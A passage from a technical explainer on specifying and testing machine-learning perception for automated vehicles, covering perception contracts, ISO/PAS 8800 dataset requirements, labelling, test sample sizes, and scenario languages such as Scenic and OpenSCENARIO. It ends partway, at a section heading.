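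Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft starts about 2.3 kilometres out and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes down to touchdown. An algorithm samples the perception system's errors under varying light, fits a contract to them and calculates everywhere the aircraft could go. If the aircraft could leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions more finely, removes the light conditions with the worst errors and tries again.

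After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of light conditions and a contract under which it could prove the landing safe. The contract, fitted to about 40,000 samples, contained 92.4% of the perception outputs. All 30 simulated landings under the permitted light conditions succeeded, whereas 8 of 10 under the excluded ones failed.

One of the excluded conditions was low sun, which the experiment represented with a spotlight 14 to 23 degrees from the runway. In normal daylight, its glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dim light, the same spotlight helped, and the algorithm kept those conditions. An ODD that sets separate limits for brightness and sun angle would either permit the glare or ban safe landings.

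The proof shows that the vehicle is safe if perception obeys the contract, but how often perception obeys it is only estimated from samples. In this study, 7.6% of the samples broke the contract, and the proof doesn't cover an aircraft whose perception does so. The 7.6% figure also doesn't show whether the violations are scattered harmlessly over many approaches or concentrated in one. The simulated landings are encouraging, but an aircraft that failed in 9% of landings would still complete 30 in a row about 6% of the time. For a second study, of a racing drone, Li and colleagues required only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was so sensitive. They add that the guarantees make sense only if conditions in use follow the distribution from which they sampled.

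### Correcting perception on the road

On the road, the vehicle has only the output of its perception system, not the true state x. It can still use a contract in reverse, by computing which true states could have produced that output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network to do this for a real quadcopter with a camera. For each estimate of the landing pad's position, the network returned a region that should contain the true position. On test data, the region missed the true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller allowed for the whole region, but not when it used only the estimate.

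*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that keep their lane and follow another vehicle. The software predicts a set of possible true states, picks the most dangerous one and drives as if it were true. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers were combined into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the neural networks, the car crashed or left its lane in the 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these (73%) safe, and on average the car took 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

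Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather, the correction prevented failure in all 15 with one controller but only 6 with another. So a developer who changes the shuttle's planner can't assume the old perception requirement is still good enough.

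This kind of correction works better when the detector reports a wrong distance than when it misses a person. If the shuttle's detector sometimes reports an empty road when someone is standing there, a pedestrian could be directly ahead whenever it reports an empty road, and a shuttle that always prepared for the most dangerous possibility would never leave the stop.

### Rules that cover part of the behaviour

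Engineers can also write rules that every correct output must satisfy but that don't fully determine it. Salay and colleagues gave an example in 2017: a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. Developers can build such a rule into training or use it afterwards to discard false detections. Unlike a training set, the rule applies to every possible image, and Salay and Czarnecki consider this the property that makes specifications valuable for safety.

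The height rule can remove a false pedestrian, such as a tall advertising column, but it can't restore a real one that the detector missed. It may reduce misses indirectly, though. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* points out that developers can accept more false detections in exchange for fewer misses if a later filter reliably catches the false detections.

But a filter can also discard real people. A detector calculates height from distance, so if it overestimates the distance to a 1.9-metre man by half, it calculates his height as 2.85 metres and the rule discards the detection. The speed filter that discarded the skateboarder in ISO's example was the same sort of rule. The emergency brake in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has a related requirement to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data, but a person in an unusual costume may not resemble that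 data either. Slowing the shuttle when a detection breaks a rule would be safer than ignoring the detection.

### Networks without a separate perception output

All these methods require a point in the software where engineers can read what the vehicle has perceived. Some developers train a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a planned path. Such a network has no list of pedestrians to check for misses and no reported distance to compare with a contract. Salay and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the separate software unit on which ISO 26262 relies "no longer exists" in this design. Even if researchers find a part of the network that seems to detect people, retraining the network on slightly different data may change that part arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs.

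Developers can have the network also output a list of pedestrians, or a written explanation like those from Alpamayo R1, the model in NVIDIA's noise tests. Such an output helps the safety argument only if the planned path depends on it, because otherwise the network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits them.

The specification for the whole vehicle still applies to an end-to-end network because it does not refer to a detector, but testing it takes much more driving. In the stopped-car study, 1,546 labelled frames were enough to calculate a limit of 1 in 10,000 per encounter, given the doubtful assumption about independence. To support the same limit for an end-to-end network with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 complete encounters without a crash. With one encounter every 500 metres, that is 15,000 kilometres of driving for a single hazard, and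 testers would have to repeat it whenever the network was retrained.

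## Specifying perception through datasets and labels

All the miss rates so far come from comparing a detector's output with labels. The people who wrote the labels therefore decided what the detector should have seen, and an assessor can read the dataset as the document that states the requirement. For the shuttle, that document might have four parts:

| Part | What it decides | What it leaves open |
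|---|---|---|
| Class list | People on foot and in wheelchairs count as "pedestrian" | What to call someone on a scooter |
| Labelling guide | Labellers draw a box around anyone at least 20% visible | How a labeller judges 20% |
| Sampling plan | The developer records 200 hours in the district, a quarter of them after dark | Who happens to walk past |
| Acceptance metric | The detector must find 99.8% of labelled people within 24 metres | Who the other 0.2% are |

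A developer could easily choose these entries for convenience, but each one changes what the shuttle does on the road.

### The class list and the labelling guide

If the labelling guide puts a woman on an electric scooter in the class "pedestrian", the planner may predict that she will move at walking pace. If it puts her in a separate class for riders, a test that scores only pedestrians won't count the times the detector misses her. If the guide doesn't mention scooters, each labeller decides alone and the detector is trained on inconsistent labels.

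Labellers need to know where to draw the box around a partly hidden person. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI using a traffic sign detector. The example's labelling rule requires each box to contain the whole sign, including any part behind an obstacle.

The same rule would matter for the shuttle if its software estimated distance from height. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a 1.8-metre pedestrian who is 18 metres away. If labellers box only the visible half, the detector learns to do the same, and software that uses a fixed height of 1.8 metres for pedestrians calculates a distance of 36 metres. The shuttle needs 17.9 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it would brake too late. Boxing the whole body avoids this error, but labellers then have to guess where the feet are.

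Annotators also need to know when not to draw a box. Below the 20% threshold, a person gets no label, so training treats the visible part as background and the test counts a detection there as a false alarm. A child whose head just shows above a car bonnet may fall below the threshold. A threshold probably makes labels more consistent, but it also trains the detector to ignore some people who are about to step out.

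### The sampling plan and the acceptance metric

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify the content of driving data in detail, because the combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. A sampling plan can require rain at dusk, for example, but it can't list every umbrella. Abrecht and colleagues would use the ODD to decide where and when to record, and rely on real roads to supply the details at random.

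The plan also sets priorities among errors. Standard training gives every example equal weight, but a safety engineer cares more about some errors than others. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers can correct for this by over-sampling severe cases. If the shuttle's developer includes every image of a child twice, errors on those images count twice as much during training.

Over-sampling in a test set means that the measured miss rate no longer estimates the rate on the road. Hawkins recommends balanced classes for development data but not for verification data, yet adds extra images of difficult conditions, such as obscured signs in fog and low light, to the verification set. These images are useful, but a tester who wants to estimate the miss rate on the road must weight them by how often such conditions occur there, or score them separately.

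The acceptance metric has to define a correct detection. Tests commonly use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are the same size and span 60 centimetres at the pedestrian's distance, but the detector's box is 30 centimetres too far left. The score is 30/90, or 0.33. A test that requires 0.5 records a miss, although the shuttle would probably brake anyway.

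### What examples can convey

One large advantage of labelled data over written rules is that omissions are easier to fix. Salay and Czarnecki's definition of a pedestrian excluded wheelchair users, and fixing it would require a better theory of what a pedestrian looks like. With a dataset, the developer can add photographs of wheelchair users and label them "pedestrian".

The photographs also include details that people writing a rule would not think to mention, such as how a wet coat reflects headlights. A developer who discovers a new kind of detection failure can add that case without rewriting the rest of the dataset.

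Like any list of samples, a dataset has the disadvantage that labelling five hundred wheelchair users doesn't determine whether the detector will recognise the next one.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle. Developers analyse how the data could fall short, write requirements, design and build the dataset, verify and validate it, and maintain it.

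According to Hawkins, developers must identify possible insufficiencies in the data, their root causes, and how they could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies, each traceable to a safety requirement for the AI system. The life cycle must also allow developers to repeat this process, because vehicles in service will reveal further gaps.

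If the shuttle's plan calls for a quarter of the recordings to be made after dark, a dataset with that share passes verification. It can still fail validation if everyone recorded after dark wore a light-coloured coat.

None of this specifies how many images to collect or how accurate the labels must be. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for such detailed requirements. The document instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. Two developers could therefore follow it and produce very different datasets, and an assessor would have to judge their safety arguments.

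The 2024 document is still the current text, but ISO now lists it as due for revision, and a full ISO 8800 series is at a very early stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary, and *Part 2*, which will set general requirements for any AI technology. The scope of Part 2 leaves refinements for machine learning to later parts, so detailed rules about datasets may not appear until then. Work also began in June 2026 on two supporting reports, one that will apply the existing document to automotive examples and another titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

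### From a hazard to a dataset requirement

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) proposes a framework for following ISO/PAS 8800. Developers first map each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to requirements on the data. They then check the dataset against properties such as completeness, independence and representativeness, and use established hazard analysis methods to look for further gaps.

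Suppose the hazard is that the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian after dark. The framework offers four methods:

- Fault tree analysis starts from the hazard and works backwards. The shuttle didn't brake because the detector missed her, and one possible cause is that the training set contained few people at night.
- A hazard and operability study applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. Analysts would ask what happens if it has no night images, fewer children than the street, or wrong boxes.
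- Failure mode and effects analysis starts from one failure in the process, such as a labeller who skips a person, and follows its effects forward.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions, for example when the conditions on the road drift away from those in the training data.

Each cause should lead to a requirement. For the shuttle, one might be "The training set shall contain at least 5,000 different people recorded below 10 lux".

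Abbaspour and colleagues don't trace any single hazard through to such a number. They give sample requirements of at least 2,200 frames in a test set and at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. In their example tests of the second requirement, 10,000 annotated images pass, while 9,999 fail, as do 11,000 images of which only 9,500 are annotated. But 10,000 annotated photographs of an empty car park would also pass. Checking the number is easy, but a safety case needs a justification for it, which is hard to provide.

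Hawkins does follow one case through, for stop signs:

1. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. From the frame rate, speed and braking distance, engineers conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A separate requirement limits false detections.
3. They convert these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must reach it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
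4. Five dataset requirements follow. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Boxes must contain the whole sign. The dataset must have equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, and must cover every viable combination of the conditions in step 3.

Every dataset requirement now has a reason, which is a clear improvement on a count alone. The conversion in step 3 is weaker, because a score of 0.90 doesn't imply that the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames. A detector with fewer false alarms can miss more signs and still reach the same score. Hawkins accepts that the developer has to justify the threshold separately.

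The data in the example also fit the requirements less well than they first appear to. They are about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The developers removed signs that don't apply in the UK, but the dataset still lacks British signs that Germany doesn't have. They also merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the dataset. The shortage of photographs therefore changed the specification, because a detector trained on this dataset can't tell those warnings apart.

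Covering the combinations of conditions is harder still. The stated levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 with 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations aren't viable, and the developers add synthetic images where heavy rain is too rare, but many combinations would still have one image or none.

### When labellers disagree

Companies often buy labels from suppliers, so they have to write down what a correct label looks like. Otherwise they will find it hard to reject a bad delivery. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same group interviews in which practitioners described their difficulties with the ODD. The most critical annotation problems in those interviews were inconsistent manual labels and missing specifications and guidelines for labelling. For the data themselves,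 practitioners lacked common metrics for variety and clear guidance on process, and data selection was often opaque.

One interviewee described choosing new data by looking for cases where the model was uncertain. This is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, but it lets the model influence its own specification. If the shuttle's detector mistakes a crouching man for a litter bin with high confidence, this method won't select more pictures of crouching men.

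Hawkins warns that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows, and recommends training the labellers and checking random samples of their work. These measures help when a labeller breaks a rule. For example, if the guide requires a box around anyone at least 20% visible and a labeller skips someone who is 60% visible, a reviewer can correct the mistake.

Sometimes two labellers follow the guide and still disagree. One judges that a woman behind a van is 15% visible, the other says 25%, and nobody can show that either is wrong. A majority vote would hide the fact that the guide doesn't settle the case. The developer would do better to record the disagreement, because it shows where the specification is vague.

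### Rare groups in an average

A detector can meet its overall target while failing one group of people badly. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, write the total risk as a weighted sum:

R = Σ p(o) × R(o)

Here p(o) is the share of cases in group o and R(o) is the average loss in that group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 200 of the pedestrians the shuttle encounters. If the detector misses 10% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, the overall miss rate is 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 10%, or about 0.15%. The shuttle meets its target of finding 99.8% of people, although it misses wheelchair users a hundred times as often as others.

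Total risk is a poor acceptance metric because it gives little weight to errors in rare groups. Moustafa and colleagues write that even small errors in these groups can significantly raise the total, but their formula multiplies those errors by a small p(o).

Their acceptance condition avoids the problem by applying to each operating condition separately:

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Under condition o, the detector's performance s must reach the target τ with a probability of at least 1 − α. A failure to meet this requirement is either a data gap, where there are too few images for a reliable estimate, or a confirmed performance gap, where the detector is clearly not good enough. The first calls for more test images and the second for a better detector.

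Testers can calculate a miss rate only for groups that the dataset records. If a dataset labels wheelchair users only as "pedestrian", testers can't calculate a separate miss rate for them.

### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the detector misses at most a fraction p of pedestrians. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of testing n independent pedestrians without a miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

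(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 pedestrians with no misses. With one miss, the number rises to about 47,000.

The test is also hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 30,000 pedestrians. Safety claims based on mileage require a lot of driving for the same statistical reason.

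Claims about rare groups require far more data. A random sample of 30,000 pedestrians would contain about 150 wheelchair users, and detecting all 150 would support only a claim that the miss rate for that group is below 2%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for wheelchair users from ordinary recordings, the developer would need about six million pedestrians. Seeking out wheelchair users to record would be much cheaper, but the claim would hold only if those recorded are typical of the ones the shuttle will meet.

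Video can make a test look larger than it is. A camera recording ten frames per second takes 50 images of a person who is in view for five seconds, so 30,000 such images contain only 600 people. If the detector tends to find a person in every frame or in none, the sample size is 600, and the test supports a claimed miss rate of 0.5%, fifty times higher than 1 in 10,000.

When images of the same person are partly correlated, statisticians divide the total number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 images are worth roughly 1,200 independent ones. Even images of 30,000 different people aren't fully independent if the developer recorded them on the same street on one sunny afternoon. Abbaspour and colleagues also warn against splitting consecutive frames between training and test data,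 because the detector would then be tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on.

### When the labels are wrong

The calculation also depends on the labels being correct. Suppose a test set has labels for 100,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 100 of them, a rate of 0.1%. If the labellers overlooked another 1,000 people, about 1% of the total, the test does not measure whether the detector found them. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if the detector found them all, to about 1.1%, if it missed them all. People whom labellers overlook are probably hard to see, so the detector may well have missed many of them too.

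Labels can also wrongly mark objects as people. If 1,000 of the 100,000 labels mark posters or shop dummies, a perfect detector would ignore them and have a miss rate of 1%. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% must have reported at least 900 of these objects as people, perhaps because the training labels contained the same mistake.

A label error rate of 1% is not unusually high. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. These labels mostly name a category for a whole example, so the figures don't transfer directly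 to boxes around pedestrians.

The developer can review all 100 recorded misses in an afternoon and remove those caused by bad labels. It is much harder to find people whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked, because comparing the labels with the detector's output does not reveal them. An auditor would need a better record of who was there, for example from lidar or a second team of labellers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 people lack a label, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 people and find every one labelled.

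## Writing driving scenarios in a formal language

A dataset contains only situations someone happened to record. If nobody stepped out from behind a parked van during the shuttle's 200 hours of recording, engineers can't use the test set to check how the detector handles this. They can instead describe the situation and then create it in a simulator or on a test track.

Two testers would both understand the sentence "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches" but would build different tests from it, because it leaves out the shuttle's speed, its distance from the pedestrian when they step out, and what counts as a pass. A scenario language is a programming language for supplying these details. Its users can set a value or range for each quantity and specify when each event happens. If they also write the pass criterion in formal logic, a computer can run and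 score the test.

### The van scenario as a program

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a language of that name. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects in space. The first version described only still scenes, and a longer paper, *Scenic* (2020), extended the language to movement over time. In slightly simplified Scenic, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the van scenario could look like this:

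```
 1  hour = Range(7, 23)
 2  param time = hour
 3  speed = Range(5.6, 11.1)
 4  gap = Range(10, 40)
 5  behavior StepOut():
 6      while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
 7          wait
 8      do CrossRoad(1.5)
 9  ego = Shuttle on route, with behavior Drive(speed)
10  spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
11  van = Van left of spot by 0.25
12  person = Pedestrian ahead of van by 0.5, with behavior StepOut()
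13  require (distance from ego to person) > 40
14  require gap > 2.5 + 1.2*speed + speed*speed/10
15  require[0.5] hour > 20
```

- Line 1 draws a time between 7 am and 11 pm, with every value equally likely, and line 2 passes it to the simulator.
- Line 3 draws the shuttle's speed, from 20 to 40 km/h. Line 4 draws its distance from the person when they set off.
- Lines 5 to 8 define the person's behaviour. They wait until the shuttle is within that distance and then cross at 1.5 m/s. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses a similar distance trigger for a badly parked car that pulls out into traffic.
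- Line 9 puts the shuttle on its route. Scenic uses the name `ego` for the object from whose position it views the scene.
- Line 10 picks a random point on the kerb, and line 11 parks the van 25 centimetres from it. Scenic calculates where the van's centre must be from its width.
- Line 12 places the person just beyond the van's front bumper, where the van hides them from a shuttle approaching from the rear.
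- Line 13 makes the shuttle start more than 40 metres away, so that the person doesn't set off immediately.
- Line 14 removes collisions that no detector could prevent at that speed. The person needs about 0.7 seconds to walk clear of the van, and the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds later. The shuttle therefore travels for 1.2 seconds at full speed before it starts to brake. The 2.5 metres are the distance from the shuttle's centre, where Scenic measures from, to its front.
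- Line 15 makes at least half the scenes take place after 8 pm.

The program doesn't set the van's model or colour. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares how well large and small language models write Scenic code, explains that Scenic can choose such attributes at random. One short script can therefore produce many different scenes.

### Sampling by rejection

Lines 13 and 14 are hard requirements, which every scene must satisfy. Scenic also has default requirements, for example that objects must not overlap. It draws values for everything in the program, checks the requirements, and discards the scene and starts again if any of them fails. If p(s) is the original probability of scene s and P(R) is the probability that a random scene satisfies all the requirements R, an accepted scene has probability

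p(s | R) = p(s) / P(R)

This method is exact but can be slow, and it never finishes if the requirements contradict each other. Fremont and colleagues speed it up by first removing positions that can't work, such as those so close to the edge of the road that a car would stick out past it. The reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds.

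Rejection also changes the mix of scenes. Line 14 discards about a third of all draws, but the share is 8% at 20 km/h and 60% at 40 km/h. Scenes at the top speed are therefore less than half as common as scenes at the lowest speed, even though line 3 makes all speeds equally likely. A crash rate averaged over the accepted scenes would probably make the shuttle look safer than it is, so testers should check the speeds in those scenes.

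Line 15 is a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise ignores. When Scenic ignores it, three in sixteen scenes still fall after 8 pm by chance, so 59% of all scenes do.

### Defining a pass

Testers need to keep the pass criterion separate from the `require` lines and apply it to every accepted run. If the criterion were another `require` line, Scenic would discard every run with a collision, and the shuttle would pass all the remaining runs.

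They can write one in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Let d(t) be the clearance in metres between the shuttle and the person at time t, and v(t) the shuttle's speed in metres per second. One criterion for a ten-second run is

φ = G[0,10] (d(t) ≥ 1 or v(t) ≤ 0.1)

G means "always", so throughout the ten seconds the shuttle must be at least a metre from the person or practically stationary. Without the second condition, the shuttle would fail whenever someone came within a metre of it after it had stopped.

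A computer can also calculate how narrowly the shuttle passed or failed. This number is the robustness value ρ, which has nothing to do with small changes to an image. Each comparison becomes a margin, such as d(t) − 1. "Or" takes the larger of two margins, "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the smallest over time:

ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 1, 0.1 − v(t))

A positive value means that the run satisfies φ, and a negative value means that it violates φ.

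| Run | Clearance at the critical moment | Speed at that moment | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops well short | 3.2 m | 0 m/s | 2.2 |
| The shuttle stops and the person walks close past it | 0.6 m | 0 m/s | 0.1 |
| The shuttle drives past without slowing | 1.1 m | 11.1 m/s | 0.1 |
| The shuttle is still moving when it gets too close | 0.4 m | 3 m/s | −0.6 |

The second and third runs have the same value, although the third is far more dangerous. This happens because the formula compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. Engineers therefore have to decide how to scale each margin, particularly if they use ρ to guide an automated search for failures.

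### OpenSCENARIO

The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM) publishes two scenario standards under the name OpenSCENARIO. ASAM (2026) released the current version of OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), 2.2.0, on 19 March and version 1.4.0 of OpenSCENARIO XML on 19 May.

An XML file is a script of triggers and actions. It might state that the person walks along a given path at 1.5 m/s when the shuttle is 20 metres away. This format suits tests that have to be exact. A DSL program describes the intended situation, and a tool works out the details. The two formats began as versions 1.x and 2.x of one standard, but they are incompatible, and ASAM's *5 Backward compatibility* states that ASAM doesn't directly support conversion between them.

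A DSL program accepts or rejects a trace, which is a record of the state of every road user throughout a run. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* defines three ways to combine actions:

- `serial`: "A, then B" accepts a trace from t₀ to t₂ if there is a time t₁ in between such that A accepts the part before t₁ and B accepts the part after it.
- `parallel`: A and B each accept part of the trace, and these parts overlap. By default they start together but may end at different times.
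- `one_of`: at least one of the actions accepts the trace.

In the van scenario, the shuttle's drive would run in parallel with two actions in series, the person waiting and then walking. A constraint would put the shuttle 10 to 40 metres away when the walk begins. Unlike Scenic, the DSL has no built-in probability distributions, although ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) notes that external code can supply them.

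These rules can permit more than an author intends. In one of ASAM's examples, a vehicle starts a phase at a standstill and ends it at 10 km/h. The vehicle may exceed 10 km/h in between, because the constraints apply only at the start and end. If the van scenario constrained the person's walking speed in the same way, a tool could make them sprint into the road and then slow to 1.5 m/s, which would give the detector less time.

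ASAM also separates accepting a trace from passing a test, and the vehicle under test can cause a rejection. Suppose the scenario requires the shuttle to be travelling at 30 km/h or more when the person sets off. If the shuttle sensibly slows down near parked vans, the program rejects every run and the shuttle gets no credit for slowing down. Testers should report how many runs the program rejected and why.

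### Finding runs that fit

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that generates runs from part of the DSL. A solver first looks for a plan on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner then turns the plan into paths that vehicles can drive, and a monitor checks the resulting trace against the original program.

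The tool generated ten runs for each of seven scenarios, and all 70 fitted their programs. But the runs for each scenario were very similar, because the solver usually made a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. Bartocci and colleagues then drew values such as the starting distances at random and generated 50 runs per scenario. These runs varied much more, but the monitor rejected some, and the tool sometimes ran out of time. An assessor should therefore check how much a developer's runs differ as well as how many there are.

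All seven scenarios involve only vehicles. The grid would be too coarse for the van scenario, because one metre of walking changes whether the shuttle's cameras can see the person.

### When tools disagree

The DSL standard lets each tool choose among the runs that fit a program, so two tools can produce different runs from the same program and both be correct. An XML file leaves tools less freedom, but ASAM warns that different simulators may still give different results.

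Some of the differences come from how tools treat movement. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* distinguishes actions that must reproduce the specified values exactly from actions that must respect physical limits. For the first kind, a tool may let a vehicle move in ways no real vehicle could. Tools can also differ in how they treat pedestrians. The Eclipse Foundation says its openPASS simulator handles them internally as simplified vehicles.

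Tools also support different parts of the standard. The documentation for an OpenSCENARIO engine from the Eclipse Foundation lists lane coordinates as supported but not coordinates relative to another road user. A tester who defined the person's position relative to the van might have to rewrite the scenario for this engine.

Small differences between simulators can change a test's result. Suppose one simulator gives the person a speed of 1.5 m/s immediately, while another accelerates the person to that speed over half a second. In the second, the person reaches every subsequent point a quarter of a second later. The shuttle travels 2.8 metres in that time at 40 km/h, which could be enough to turn a pass into a fail. Testers can find such cases by saving the trace from each simulator and checking all the traces with the same program and criterion φ.

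### Scenic's detector experiments

Fremont and colleagues tested Scenic on squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars. Using images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, they trained the network on 4,000 general scenes and then wrote programs for good and bad conditions. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of actual cars that the network finds.

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
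|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Rainy nights mainly caused false detections, while recall stayed about the same as on the general images. If the shuttle's detector behaved the same way, rain at night would make the shuttle brake unnecessarily rather than miss more people.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network on 5,000 images captured while the game's software drove around at random. They then replaced 5% of these images with Scenic scenes in which one car partly hid another. On test images of such scenes, mean precision over eight training runs rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and results on ordinary images stayed the same. Recall rose only from 65.7% to 67.3%, which is within the variation between runs, so there is little evidence that the network missed fewer cars.

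The third experiment started from an image of one car that the network had detected as three. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that varied some features of the scene and kept the rest fixed. Precision was 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour, but 50.5% when they varied the background. After more such tests, they concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error. They then replaced a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars, which raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%. Recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%, a small drop that the developer of a pedestrian detector would still need to investigate.

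When a program generates the scene, engineers can diagnose an error by changing one feature at a time. This would be hard with photographs, because two street photographs usually differ in many respects at once. Engineers also know where every object in a generated scene is, so they don't need people to label the images.

### What the camera sees

In these experiments, "rainy" meant one of the game's 14 weather settings. Scenic passes weather and time parameters to the simulator without defining what they mean, so line 2 of the van scenario doesn't specify how dark the image is. One simulator might show 9 pm as dusk and another as night with street lamps, and the detector might find the person in only one of the images. OpenSCENARIO has the same limitation. ASAM states in an earlier edition of the XML standard that a file can set the weather but that the standard doesn't specify how a simulator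 should interpret it.

Even visibility is only approximate in the first version of Scenic. The test `ego can see person` checks distance and viewing angle but ignores objects in between. It counts a person completely hidden by the van as visible, so an engineer can't use it to confirm that the van hides the person.

The program and φ together precisely specify the layout of the street, how the person moves and what the shuttle must achieve. This is a partial specification of the situation, and on its own it does not describe pixels. It is still valuable because a proof about the whole vehicle needs a model of the environment, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that a Scenic program can serve as one.

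### Scenarios written by language models

Writing these programs by hand is slow. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) presents a pipeline that generates them from crash reports in a US government database. The database has more than 2,500 detailed reports, each containing a written account and a diagram. The pipeline uses language models to extract the scenario from both, expresses it in an extended version of Scenic, and generates thousands of variations of each crash.

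A generated program has to be valid, meaning it runs, and faithful, meaning it reproduces the event in the report. Software can check validity. ScenicNL, an earlier system described in the same paper, uses compiler error messages to correct the syntax. Checking faithfulness is harder because someone has to compare the program with the report.

*ScenicRules* (2026) gave a language model an introduction to Scenic, several example programs and a one-paragraph description of a collision. Most of the programs the model wrote followed Scenic's structure and syntax closely. Minor errors remained, particularly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours.

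An error that looks minor in the code can make the test useless. In English, a person "behind a van" is hidden by it. In Scenic, `behind van` means at the van's rear, the side the shuttle approaches from. If a language model translated the phrase literally in line 12, the person would stand in full view. The program would run and the detector would probably pass, but the test would no longer include a hidden pedestrian. Thousands of variations of the program would contain the same mistake.

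Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a second language model to critique each scenario before simulation, then use the simulation results to choose further scenarios. This may catch many errors, but the second model could misread "behind" in the same way as the first, and a good simulation result wouldn't reveal the mistake.

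For a more independent check, someone who hasn't read the crash report could watch the simulation and describe what happens, and a reviewer could compare the description with the report. Suppose 95 of 100 generated programs run and 80 of those match their reports. The five that don't run do little harm, because their failure is obvious. The 15 that run but don't match are worse, because they count as completed tests of crashes they don't reproduce.

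## Building a scenario library and measuring its coverage

Engineers can describe a traffic situation precisely in a scenario language, but they still have to decide which situations to describe. Developers build scenario libraries from recorded traffic, accident records and expert knowledge. They then measure coverage to support the claim that the library contains enough of what the vehicle will meet on the road. Much of this practice goes back to PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving that ran from 2016 to 2019.

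### Replacing billions of test kilometres

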